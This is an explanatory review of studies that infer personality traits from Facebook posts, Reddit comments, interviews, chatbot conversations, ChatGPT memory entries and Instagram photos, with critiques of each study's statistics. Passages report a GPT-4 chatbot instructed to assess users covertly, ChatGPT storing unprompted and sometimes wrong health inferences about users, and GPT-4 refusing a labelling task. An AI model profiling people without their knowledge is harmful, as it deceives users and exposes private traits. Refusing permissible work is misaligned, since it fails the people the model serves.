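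Fixed word categories need data from fewer people, and Schwartz and colleagues recommend them for small samples or for testing a specific theory. But results from these categories vary between studies. For openness, about half of the LIWC correlations in the Facebook data had the opposite sign to those for Yarkoni's bloggers.

To compare the two methods, Schwartz and colleagues trained models on 75% of their volunteers and tested them on the rest. Open-vocabulary models were more accurate than LIWC models for every trait, and adding LIWC to the open vocabulary did not improve them. The table shows their results alongside those of a later study by much the same team, which used questionnaires of different lengths. None of the results are corrected for unreliability.

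| Trait | Schwartz: LIWC | Schwartz: open vocabulary | Park: all questionnaires | Park: 20 items | Park: 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Extraversion | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

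### Language scores as a personality test

The later study, *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014), examined whether scores from language behave like scores from a personality test, which requires more evidence than a correlation with self-reports. The sample was 71,556 myPersonality users who had written at least 1,000 words (the median was 2,933). Park and colleagues used 66,732 of them for training and 4,824 for testing. The test group was not random, because the researchers favoured people who had filled in extra questionnaires.

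For each of the 24,530 words and phrases, the model had one feature for how often the person wrote it and another for whether they ever did. The 2,000 topics brought the total to 51,060 features. For each trait, Park and colleagues removed the features that had little or no correlation with it, then compressed the rest into 5,106 components with a fast version of the SVD used on Likes. Finally, they fitted a ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights. They chose the settings using only the training group.

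The average correlation with self-reports was 0.38. It was 0.41 for people who answered 100 questionnaire items and 0.34 for those who answered 20, as expected if measurement error in the questionnaire lowers the correlation. These results are close to those from Likes in 2013, and openness and extraversion again had the highest correlations.

Friends had rated 745 of the people in the test group. The friends' ratings correlated 0.32 with the self-reports, and the language scores correlated 0.39. The difference was not statistically significant on average, and the model was clearly more accurate only for openness. Averaging the two sets of scores gave a correlation of 0.45, so each contained some information that the other lacked. Park and colleagues point out that friends' ratings usually correlate 0.40 to 0.60 with self-reports in other research, and they attribute the weaker result to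 the friends' ten-item form.

In the 2015 comparison of Likes with human judges, friends using the same app reached 0.49. Correcting 0.32 for a form reliability of 0.43, which is plausible for two items per trait, also gives 0.49. The 2015 figure therefore looks like a corrected one, although many of the volunteers in the language study had also answered shorter questionnaires about themselves.

To test stability, Park and colleagues scored the same people on separate six-month blocks of posts. Scores from consecutive blocks correlated 0.70 on average, from 0.62 for neuroticism to 0.76 for conscientiousness. With a year between the blocks, the average fell to 0.61. These correlations are near the usual range for questionnaires. But the analysis included only people who wrote at least 1,000 words in each block, and someone who posts about football every week will get a stable score even if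 posting about football is unrelated to the trait.

The language scores were worse than questionnaires at distinguishing traits. Conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated 0.17 on the questionnaire but 0.44 in the language scores. Park and colleagues suggest that the model relies on the same words for both traits, with "great" and "wonderful" raising both scores and swearing lowering them. Removing the shared words would probably separate the traits better but make the scores somewhat less accurate.

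They also compared self-reported and language-based personality scores with 14 outside measures. Life satisfaction correlated 0.24 with self-reported extraversion and 0.13 with extraversion inferred from language. Most of the outside measures were also questionnaires, which favors self-reports because the same person answers both in the same way. The number of Facebook friends, which did not come from a questionnaire, correlated 0.23 with extraversion inferred from language and 0.18 with self-reported extraversion.

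Park and colleagues warn that a model trained on status updates may not work on tweets or on text from outside social media. Each new source may need its own model, and therefore its own sample of people with known personality scores.

### Reddit and the PANDORA dataset

Few researchers can recruit tens of thousands of people, and fewer can get their posts since Facebook tightened access. Matej Gjurković and colleagues at the University of Zagreb turned to Reddit, a site of topic-based forums where people write under pseudonyms and often post their results from online personality tests. Gjurković's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025), describes how the team turned these posts into personality labels. They used search patterns and classifiers to find comments that reported a result, had people check them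 by hand, and converted the scores to a common scale.

The resulting dataset, PANDORA, has 17 million comments by more than 10,000 users, some with known age, gender and location. Most of the personality labels come from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 types and which academic psychologists mostly reject. About a tenth as many users have Big Five scores, so models of the Big Five can be trained on only a small part of the dataset.

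Correlations with the Big Five scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.4. Extraversion was the most predictable trait, and openness, which led in the Facebook studies, did worse. The way the team obtained the labels could explain part of this:

- The scores come from different questionnaires of different lengths, which adds noise that a common scale cannot remove.
- The sample contains only people who took a test and chose to publish the result. They were more open and less extraverted than the general population. If their openness scores also spread only 70% as widely as those of Facebook users, a correlation of 0.42 would fall to about 0.31 for that reason alone.
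- The label sits in the person's own comments. Unless researchers remove every comment that discusses the result, the model can find the answer in the text.

Gjurković also found that the same text predicts age and gender much better than personality. Models classified gender correctly more than 90% of the time and predicted age with a correlation of up to 0.7. Because traits differ by age and gender, a model in any study of this kind could predict personality partly by detecting age and gender. If women scored half a standard deviation higher than men on neuroticism, a model that recognised gender perfectly and nothing else would correlate 0.24 with neuroticism in a sample with equal numbers of each. The Facebook models reached 0.31 to 0.35 for that trait, but they had no separate information on gender or age to check how much the words add.

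The thesis proposes a method called SIMPA, which replaces the long list of word weights with readable evidence. It starts from questionnaire items, finds statements with similar meanings in the person's comments, and adds up the matches for each trait. A comment such as "I never know what to say to strangers at parties" would match the extraversion item "Don't talk a lot" and lower the extraversion score. A reader can look at the comments behind a score and judge whether they support it. SIMPA can also leave a trait unscored when it finds too few matching statements, whereas a regression always returns a number. Gjurković reports results competitive with the usual models. He used large language models to write some of the statements, but they did not handle the entire assessment, as they do in zero-shot scoring.

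### Dark traits in posts

Some researchers have applied the same methods to the *Dark Triad* of narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (manipulation and deceit) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy). Everyone has some score on these personality scales. Cockerill (2026) notes in *Bold, Mean, Disinhibited* that psychopathy is not a diagnosis in the main American psychiatric manual.

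*The Dark Side of Facebook* (Garcia and Sikström, 2013) found that 304 people's status updates predicted their psychopathy and narcissism. The abstract lists no such result for Machiavellianism. Leberecht, Nedderhoff and colleagues (2026), in the *Journal of Research in Personality*, compared seven models on 266 people recruited through Amazon's online task marketplace, Mechanical Turk. According to StudyFinds' *AI Can Tell If You're a Psychopath or Narcissist* (2026), each person supplied their 15 most recent status updates, with at least 100 words in total. The researchers turned these into 144 features, including age and gender. A random forest had the smallest errors for all three traits and beat the other models in 15 of 18 pairwise comparisons, while linear regression did badly.

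Leberecht and colleagues used data that others had collected. Their dataset began with 304 recruits, so it is probably the one from 2013. If so, the new paper compares methods on old data and does not confirm the earlier result in new people.

A sample of 266 is enough to show that posts carry some information about a trait. If a model's predictions correlated 0.30 with the questionnaire, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.19 to 0.41. That excludes zero, but it is too wide to show whether posts are a weak source or about as good as Likes. With Park and colleagues' 4,824 people, the interval would run from 0.27 to 0.33. The paper doesn't report such a correlation. It measures accuracy by an error that, according to StudyFinds, makes sense only for comparing the seven models with one another, so we can't tell from the ranking how well any of them predicts narcissism.

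Linear regression's poor results also have a simple explanation. With 144 features and about 240 people to train on, ordinary regression would make errors about 60% larger than guessing the average would, if none of the features were related to the trait. A random forest is much less prone to this, so it may have done better only because there were so few people. A regularised regression with well-chosen penalties might have done as well, but the researchers ran every model on its default settings.

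The sample provides the weakest evidence about which words mark which trait. Testing 144 features against three traits makes 432 comparisons, and about 22 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Leberecht and colleagues, who call this part of their work a first look, found that swearing and words about perception and action mattered most for psychopathy. For Machiavellianism, age and gender mattered more than the words. A study of 130 people, *Does Facebook activity reveal your dark side?*, instead linked Machiavellianism to "I" words, negative emotion and language that signals status. The sample is also too small to reveal much about extreme scorers, who attract most of the public interest. If one person in a hundred had a seriously high level of psychopathy, 266 people would include two or three.

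Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, studied fewer people but had much more text from each. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to link their Reddit accounts and fill in a 42-item questionnaire on dark traits. Of the 331 who linked an account, 171 had written enough to qualify, and the final sample was 114 people with nearly 57,000 comments. People with higher dark-trait scores more often reported being uncivil online, but no dark trait significantly predicted how toxic their comments were, or any of the other language features. Formulas that other researchers had proposed for estimating dark traits from text could not reliably replace the questionnaire either.

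People who said they insulted others, or were insulted themselves, wrote comments in more negative and emotional language. So the features picked up hostility in the text, but hostility was only weakly linked to the trait scores. One possible reason is that the first finding relates two sets of answers from the same person, and people may differ in how willing they are to admit to bad behaviour.

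The study was also too small to rule out a modest link. A study of 114 people has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.26, and the correlation must be larger to have the same chance once researchers correct for testing several traits. A model trained on public Twitter data reached correlations of about 0.25 for each of the three Dark Triad traits, and a study of this size would miss a correlation that small at least a fifth of the time.

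## Language models that rate personality without training on it

Every model described so far learned from people who had filled in a questionnaire. A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, can rate personality without that training. A user pastes in a person's posts and asks for a rating on each of the Big Five traits. Researchers call this *zero-shot scoring* because the model gets no examples of posts paired with known scores. It also needs no list of features, so anyone who has a person's writing can try it. Researchers still need questionnaires to check whether the ratings are accurate.

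### From a prompt to a score

*Systematic Evaluation of GPT-3 for Zero-Shot Personality Estimation* (Ganesan, Lal and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of GPT-3, a forerunner of the ChatGPT models. GPT-3 came fairly close to an existing trained model at sorting people into broad classes, but only when its *prompt*, the instructions and text given to the model, included information about the trait.

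In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) used a simple version of the procedure. They drew 1,000 adults from myPersonality who had answered the 100-item questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates. They split each person's latest 200 updates, which averaged 17 words each, into ten batches of 20 because the models could read only a limited amount of text at once. They prompted the model to "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions" from 1 to 5, to consider how personality might show in online posts, and to return only the numbers. They averaged the ratings over the ten batches, then averaged the results of three runs.

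Suppose the model rates one woman's extraversion 4, 3, 4, 4, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 4 on the ten batches, for an average of 3.8. If two more runs give 3.6 and 3.7, her final score is 3.7.

The runs differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Averaging removes much of this noise, and a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k runs from the reliability of one run, rel:

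reliability of the average = k × rel / (1 + (k − 1) × rel)

If one run of the model has a reliability of 0.70, averaging three runs raises it to 0.88 and averaging ten raises it to 0.96. Using the average of ten runs instead of a single run would then raise a correlation with self-reports from 0.20 to about 0.23. Averaging can't remove mistakes that the model makes in every run, such as taking a person's sarcasm for hostility.

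### Facebook posts, with and without training

Peters and Matz compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average correlation with self-reports was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, or 0.29 for the two together, with a range from 0.22 to 0.33. The last column of the table gives results for the trained model of Park and colleagues, which was tested on people who had also answered 100 items.

| Trait | GPT-3.5, zero-shot | GPT-4, zero-shot | Trained on 66,732 people |
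|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Extraversion | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.39 |

Peters and Matz call GPT-4's accuracy slightly lower than the trained model's, but they compare it with an average that includes people who answered short questionnaires. Among people who answered the same 100 items, the trained model averaged 0.41. The two studies also had similar amounts of text per person, so GPT-4 reached about three quarters of the trained model's accuracy. That is a good result for a few lines of instructions, and most correlations were near their maximum well before GPT-4 had read all 200 updates.

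The models ranked people more accurately than they estimated their scores. Both models rated people too low on conscientiousness and agreeableness and too high on neuroticism, and the errors were larger for men on all three traits. Yet when Peters and Matz calculated the correlations separately for men and women, they found no significant difference. Both findings would make sense if the models misjudged the average score of each sex but ranked people within each sex equally well. The models rated women as much more agreeable than men, while the questionnaire showed only a small gap. Since the models rated everyone too low on agreeableness, their ratings of men were further from the questionnaire scores. On extraversion, GPT-4 rated everyone too high and women higher still, and its errors were larger for women.

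The abstract also reports better accuracy for younger people, which held only for GPT-3.5. That model made larger errors for older users on openness and conscientiousness but smaller ones on agreeableness. GPT-4's errors did not differ by age, nor did either model's correlations. "Older" means the upper half of a sample with an average age of 24, so the study shows little about how well the models rate middle-aged people. Errors in how high or low a score is matter most when someone, such as an employer, compares a raw score with a fixed cut-off.

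Peters and Matz had friends' ratings for only 68 people. These ratings correlated 0.30 with the self-reports, about as strongly as the models' ratings did, and Peters and Matz conclude that the models are on a par with human observers. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.30 runs from 0.07 to 0.50, so the friends could have been much better or much worse than the models.

### Two models and two years of posts

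*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (Marengo, Montag and Settanni, 2025) tested whether the ratings are consistent across models and over time. It used Facebook data collected in Italy in 2018, from the same collection as the study of page categories described earlier. The 1,214 participants were mostly women and mostly aged 18 to 25. They had written an average of 35 posts in the year before they answered the questionnaire, and 59 in the year before that.

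The prompt was more detailed than the one in the earlier study. It described high and low scorers on each trait (an extravert is "talkative, sociable, energetic, or enthusiastic"), listed a year of posts with their dates and numbers of Likes, and asked for ratings from 1 to 7. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each rated every year of posts ten times. Gemini's ratings varied less between runs, with a single-run reliability of 0.90 to 0.98, compared with 0.64 to 0.89 for GPT-4o. Averaging ten runs brought both models to about 0.95 or higher.

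The table gives results from these averages. The agreement column compares the two models, each averaged over both years, and the stability column compares the two years, each averaged over both models. All correlations control for sex and age.

| Trait | Agreement between models | Stability between years | r with self-report | Questionnaire's internal consistency | Corrected r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
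| Openness | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Extraversion | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Neuroticism | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

The correlations in the abstract, 0.18 to 0.31, are corrected for measurement error but not labelled as corrected. The uncorrected ones range from 0.13 to 0.23. The correction may also be too large, because it uses internal consistency, which understates the reliability of a very short scale whose items cover different sides of a trait. The questionnaire had two items per trait. If the openness scale had a retest reliability of 0.70, its corrected correlation would be 0.24, not 0.31.

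The two models' ratings agreed with each other far more than with participants' self-reports. For extraversion, the correlation was 0.83 between the models and 0.23 with self-reports. The models' agreement could mean that they detect something real that a two-item scale misses, or that they share stereotypes about what extraverts post.

Averaged over the five traits, the correlation rose slightly, from about 0.14 with one model reading one year of posts to 0.17 with both models reading both years. Most of this gain seems to come from the second year of posts, because GPT-4o alone also reached 0.17 with both years.

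Marengo and colleagues also report that the ratings account for 72% of the variance in openness relative to random guessing. Their random guesses were numbers drawn evenly from 1 to 7, a very weak baseline. Guessing the average for everyone would score at least 56% on the same measure. The raw correlation of 0.20 corresponds to 4% of the variance.

### Streams of thought and interviews

The most favourable evidence comes from Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. In one sample, people recorded their spontaneous streams of thought, and in the other they kept daily video diaries. Seven commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, scored the texts. Agreement with self-reports matched or exceeded several benchmarks, including ratings by people who know the person and models trained for the purpose.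 Agreement varied between models and was highest for their average score. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which is useful evidence because it does not rest only on agreement with the personality questionnaire. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, it is still unclear whether the models rely on the same signals as human judges.

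Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, found almost the opposite. They used interviews with 555 American adults, 518 of whom had given valid answers to a ten-item questionnaire. Three models (GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model) rated the transcripts. The highest correlation between a model's trait ratings and the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. Some correlations were negative. The maximum of 0.27 reported in the abstract is for a single questionnaire item, "tends to be lazy".

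The ratings were nevertheless very consistent. Across three runs, their reliability ranged from 0.81 for agreeableness to 1.00 for conscientiousness, so random variation between runs does not explain the poor results. Asking the model to reason about the language before giving a score, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, did not help either. Correlations were below 0.06 for most traits with excerpts of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and up to 0.22 with excerpts of 1,000 tokens, but full transcripts did not raise them further.

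A third study seems to support the pessimists. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 and four small open models could classify each trait as present or absent, using student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts from PANDORA. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable. Longer prompts that described the traits reduced unusable answers but also made the models label traits "present" too often, and GPT-4 often returned a refusal instead of a label.

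However, the test was hard for reasons that have little to do with the models. Half of the Reddit texts had 25 words or fewer. The simple prompt told the model to judge the content of the text and not the person, while the correct answers came from the person's questionnaire. Di Cursi and colleagues also put the accuracy of the best earlier systems, which were trained for the task, at only about 60%. For a trait split at the median, 60% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.30. Much of the gap between this study's results and those of Peters and Matz therefore comes from how each study measures performance.

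### Embeddings and fine-tuning

Researchers can also use a language model to turn a passage into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, instead of asking it for a rating. The model splits the passage into tokens, gives each a starting list of numbers, and repeatedly adjusts each list according to the surrounding tokens. It then combines these lists into one for the whole passage, typically with 768 to 3,072 numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. For example, "I'm sick of this job" and "I've had enough of work" would have similar embeddings, although a word count would treat them as unrelated because they share almost no words.

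The numbers in the embedding then serve as features, like the 100 components that summarise a person's Likes. A regression or a small neural network learns how these features relate to the trait. This step needs people with known scores, so the method is not zero-shot scoring.

*Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (Maharjan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 935,102 PANDORA posts by users with Big Five scores. A neural network trained on embeddings had an average squared error of 527, against 766 for zero-shot ratings by GPT-4o. The network's error was 31% lower. The paper reports 45%, which is how much higher GPT-4o's error was. The typical errors were about 23 and 28 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

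The comparison favours the trained network for another reason. Maharjan and colleagues split the data into training and test sets by post rather than by author. With 1,568 authors and nearly 600 posts each, almost everyone in the test data would also have been in the training data. The network could have learned to recognise an author's favourite subjects and return the score it had already seen. GPT-4o had no such help, and its prompt wrongly described each Reddit post as a set of answers to five questions.

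Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by keeping each of the 518 interviewees in either the training or the test group. GPT-5 mini, used zero-shot, reached a correlation of 0.16 for conscientiousness and averaged about zero over the five traits. Regression on the best embeddings reached 0.57 for conscientiousness and 0.53 for agreeableness. *Fine-tuning* adjusts a language model's own weights using data from people with known scores. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but its correlation for openness was slightly negative.

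A correlation of 0.72 is much higher than any found in studies of tens of thousands of Facebook users, and there are reasons to doubt it. The test group had only about 104 people. In an earlier paper on the same interviews, *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026), no method exceeded 0.26, even though one was a regression on embeddings from a model that reached 0.48 in the later paper. With the same embeddings, the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.58 after training on 82 people but lower after training on 414.

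One possible explanation is that the model learned which group a person belonged to. The interviews came from five studies, of firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and the interviewers asked each group about its own circumstances. A model can easily tell a firefighter's interview from a student's. If a third of the variation in conscientiousness scores lay between the groups, a model that recognised the group and returned its average would reach a correlation of 0.58 without detecting any differences between people in the same group. The scores also look unusual, averaging 2.74 for conscientiousness and 2.63 for agreeableness on a scale from 1 to 5, whereas people usually rate themselves above the midpoint on both. Correlations within each group would show whether the model detected more than group membership.

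### Text, questionnaire or model?

| Study | Text per person | Questionnaire items | Average zero-shot r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Matz (GPT-4) | 200 posts, about 3,400 words | 100 | 0.31 |
| Marengo and colleagues (two models) | about 94 posts | 10 | 0.17 |
| Zhu and colleagues (GPT-5 mini) | interview, about 3,000 words | 10 | 0.01 |

The length of the questionnaire explains part of the gap between the two Facebook studies. Correcting for unreliability raises the Italian average from 0.17 to 0.25. If the 100-item questionnaire has a reliability of about 0.90, the same correction raises the other study's 0.31 to 0.33. The gap shrinks from 0.14 to 0.08, and some of the remainder may be because the Italian models were given fewer posts. But a short questionnaire can't explain the weak correlations in the interviews. Correction raises the 0.16 for conscientiousness to only 0.19 and leaves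 the negative correlations negative.

The choice of model seems to matter less. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.04 on the same posts, and the difference was not statistically significant for any trait. On the interviews, the newer GPT-5 mini did no better than GPT-4.1 mini, though both are small models. However, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that agreement with self-reports was higher for more sophisticated models and for those adapted further to the task, and that zero-shot models did worst. The newest model in any of these comparisons is GPT-5 mini, in a version from August 2025. As of early December 2026, there seem to be no published tests of the models released late in the year, so the figures may understate what current systems can do.

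The remaining possible explanation is the text. The interviews were about as long as the Facebook histories, but everyone in a group answered the same few questions, often about a stressful event. A firefighter's account of a first big fire may depend more on the fire than on the firefighter's personality. Zhu and colleagues likewise suggest that the structured format may partly explain why their zero-shot results fell below those of Wright and colleagues, whose participants could talk about anything. None of these studies varied the text while keeping the model and the questionnaire the same, but an experiment with a chatbot did.

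### What a chatbot can learn from a conversation

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with a chatbot running on GPT-4, then fill in a 60-item questionnaire. The participants knew they were talking to an AI but not what the study was about. The researchers randomly gave the chatbot one of three instructions. Afterwards GPT-4 read each transcript and rated the participant's personality three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

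| Instruction to the chatbot | Average r | Range over traits | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's Big Five traits without revealing it | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 | 65% |
| Get to know the user | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 57% |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.21 | 54% |

The percentages in the last column assume normal distributions. The model and the questionnaire were the same in all three rows, so the differences come from what the chatbot got people to talk about. Results were similar whether the researchers told participants to have a natural conversation or to use the chatbot however they liked.

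The chatbot in the first row interviewed people rather than inferring their personality passively, and what they said probably resembled their later questionnaire answers. Unlike with a questionnaire, the participants did not know what the interview was for. They rated these conversations about as natural and pleasant as ones in which the chatbot was only getting acquainted, so this kind of assessment may be hard to notice.

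The third row is the closest to ordinary use, and the result there is weak, with correlations significantly above zero for only some traits. Measuring how much people use a chatbot may not help much either. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking (2026)* found that people's traits did not reliably predict how many turns they took, how many questions they asked or how long they spent when looking for information in a conversation.

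But fifteen messages are a small sample of what regular users write. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median user had written 427 messages in 75 conversations. About a fifth of all conversations contained personal health information.

### What ChatGPT writes down about its users

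ChatGPT's memory feature also stores facts about a user and draws on them in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper for the ACM Web Conference 2026, Dash, Wu and colleagues examined these stored facts for 80 regular users, mostly from the United States and Europe. The participants had requested copies of their data, a right under European data protection law, and donated them. The data from 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 memory entries.

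ChatGPT had written 96% of the entries unprompted. Dash and colleagues counted an entry as requested if the user's message contained a term such as "remember" or "save", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. Zaman and Hoque searched in several languages and allowed for misspellings, and still found that over 95% of entries were unprompted.

According to Dash and colleagues, 52% of the entries contained psychological information. GPT-4o sorted the entries into seven kinds of mental state, such as emotions, beliefs and intentions, and matched the researchers' labels 93% of the time on a smaller sample. Some entries are intimate, such as one describing a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. But 73% of the psychological entries fell under desires, a category that also includes everyday preferences and goals.

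Dash and colleagues classify most of these entries as lasting goals and plans, which fall between passing states, such as feeling lonely this week, and stable personality traits. The entries directly state or paraphrase what the user wrote in 77% of cases, but some go further. When a user asked for bands like Nirvana, for example, ChatGPT recorded that they like Nirvana. Zaman and Hoque found more serious errors in health entries, where the memory recorded temporary symptoms as permanent diagnoses. Similarly, a neuroticism score calculated from such entries could be too high because the user had a bad month.

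Neither study compared the entries with a personality questionnaire, so nobody yet knows how well a language model could score the Big Five from them. A user's entries cover months of conversation and leave out most routine requests, which might make them more informative than 15 messages to an assistant. The entries are also changing. Zaman and Hoque, whose data end in February 2026, report that OpenAI has since announced a system that builds a profile of the user in the background from many conversations at once.

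## Pictures on Instagram and in profiles

Some people write very little online but post a photo every day, and most accounts have a profile picture. Software has to turn a picture into numbers before a model can use it, and the choice of numbers matters more for pictures than for Likes or words.

### From pixels to features

Colour is the easiest thing to measure. Software describes each pixel by its hue (the type of colour), its saturation (how intense the colour is) and its brightness, then averages these over the picture or counts the share of pixels that are red, green or blue. Some researchers convert the averages into emotional terms, using formulas from a 1994 experiment on how people react to colours. Branz, Brockmann and Hinze (2020), in *Red Is Open-Minded, Blue Is Conscientious*, use these two, among others:

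pleasure = 0.69 × brightness + 0.22 × saturation

arousal = 0.60 × saturation − 0.31 × brightness

A pale beach photo with a brightness of 0.8 and a saturation of 0.3, both on scales from 0 to 1, scores 0.62 for pleasure and −0.07 for arousal. If the owner applies a filter that doubles the saturation, the arousal score rises to 0.11, even though the photo still shows the same beach.

In *Analyzing Personality through Social Media Profile Picture Choice*, Liu, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2016) measure composition using rules from photography. They check how sharp or blurred a picture is, whether the sharp edges cluster around the subject, and whether the subject follows the rule of thirds by sitting near the lines that divide the frame into three. They also use two commercial face-reading services. One counts the faces, estimates their ages and detects smiles and glasses. The other scores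 the largest face for joy, anger, sadness and other emotions.

Image classifiers name the objects in a picture. *You Are What You Post* (Ferwerda and Tkalcic, 2018) shows the labels that Google's classifier gave one photo, including "snowboard" (0.87 confidence), "pink" (0.86), "skateboard" (0.81) and "longboard" (0.65), so a single board can count as three objects. Researchers can also skip the labels and use the 4,096 numbers that a classifier computes just before it names the object. These numbers work like text embeddings, and each one is hard to interpret on its own.

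### Instagram photos and the average guess

Bruce Ferwerda and Marko Tkalčič worked on several of the first Instagram studies. For their 2018 study, they recruited 233 Americans through Mechanical Turk and kept the 193 who passed their checks for careless answers. The participants filled in a 44-item questionnaire and gave them access to their accounts, which held 54,962 pictures. Google's classifier returned 4,090 different labels for the pictures. Ferwerda and Tkalčič grouped these labels into 17 categories, partly by software and partly by hand, and correlated each person's use of each category with the five traits.

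They report eight links between personality and the pictures people posted. Open people posted more pictures of musical instruments (0.16). Conscientious people posted more clothing (0.15) and sports (0.16), and extraverts more electronics (0.17). Agreeable people posted more clothing (0.23) and leisure (0.18), while neurotic people posted more jewelry (0.19) and less clothing (−0.18).

According to the paper, all eight correlations are significant at p < 0.001 after a correction for multiple tests. With 193 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to pass that threshold, and none of the eight does. They are exactly the correlations in the table that pass the ordinary 5% threshold of about 0.14, so it seems the correction was not applied. Seventeen categories and five traits make 85 tests, of which about four would pass at 5% by chance. Perhaps half of the eight links are therefore real,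 but we can't tell which from the data.

An earlier study by Ferwerda, Tkalčič and Markus Schedl looked at colours and filters instead, in about 200 pictures from each of 113 users. Segalin, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *What your Facebook Profile Picture Reveals about your Personality*, report that the earlier study's prediction errors ranged from 0.66 for conscientiousness to 0.95 for neuroticism, on a five-point scale. As with the Twitter profile counts, these errors mean little without the error from guessing the average for everyone.

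Skowron, Tkalčič and colleagues (2016) do give that baseline in *Fusing Social Media Cues*. They recruited Americans with both Twitter and Instagram accounts and kept 62 who had posted at least 30 tweets and 30 pictures. The table shows the typical error of their random forests in cross-validation.

| Trait | Guessing the average | Instagram image features | All Twitter and Instagram features |
|---|---|---|---|
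| Openness | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Extraversion | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Agreeableness | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Neuroticism | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Pictures alone predicted openness and agreeableness worse than guessing did, and were about 2% better than guessing on average across the five traits. The paper makes them look much better because it gives the average of the first column as 1.14, when the five numbers in that column average 0.84.

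The errors in the last column may be too small. The matching correlations with the questionnaire average 0.64, whereas the model that Park and colleagues trained on the posts of 66,732 people reached 0.38. It is hard to believe that 62 people were enough to do so much better. Skowron and colleagues computed five summary statistics for every feature and kept the features most related to each trait, but they don't say whether they chose the features afresh within each training fold. If they didn't, information leaked from the test groups and made the errors too small. The same problem could affect the image column, where the gain is already tiny.

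### Do the colour findings repeat?

Branz and colleagues came closest to repeating the earlier work in a new country. They analysed 179 students at a technical university in Nuremberg, who had posted about 16,000 pictures and filled in a 60-item questionnaire. Only some of the earlier findings reappeared. Ferwerda and colleagues had linked openness to greener pictures, but in Nuremberg openness was unrelated to green (a correlation of −0.07), and more open students posted more red (0.24) and less blue (−0.25). Yunhwan Kim and Jang Hyun Kim had found that conscientious users preferred red, but the more conscientious students in Nuremberg posted more blue (0.20) and less red (−0.20).

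Branz and colleagues suggest that the samples differed in country and social background, and that fashions in editing change. Both explanations are plausible, but chance is another. They tested 15 colour features and 29 content categories against five traits, 220 tests in all, without correcting for multiple comparisons. About 30 of the correlations pass the 5% threshold, against 11 expected by chance, and more than half of those 30 involve openness. Openness is probably related to some features of these students' pictures. For the other four traits together, the number of correlations that pass is not much higher than expected by chance.

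Their prediction errors ranged from 0.55 for agreeableness to 0.79 for neuroticism, and were smaller for all five traits than those in a comparable study by Ferwerda and Tkalčič. Branz and colleagues count this as an improvement, but students at a single university may be more alike than Mechanical Turk workers aged 18 to 64, in which case guessing the average would also produce smaller errors.

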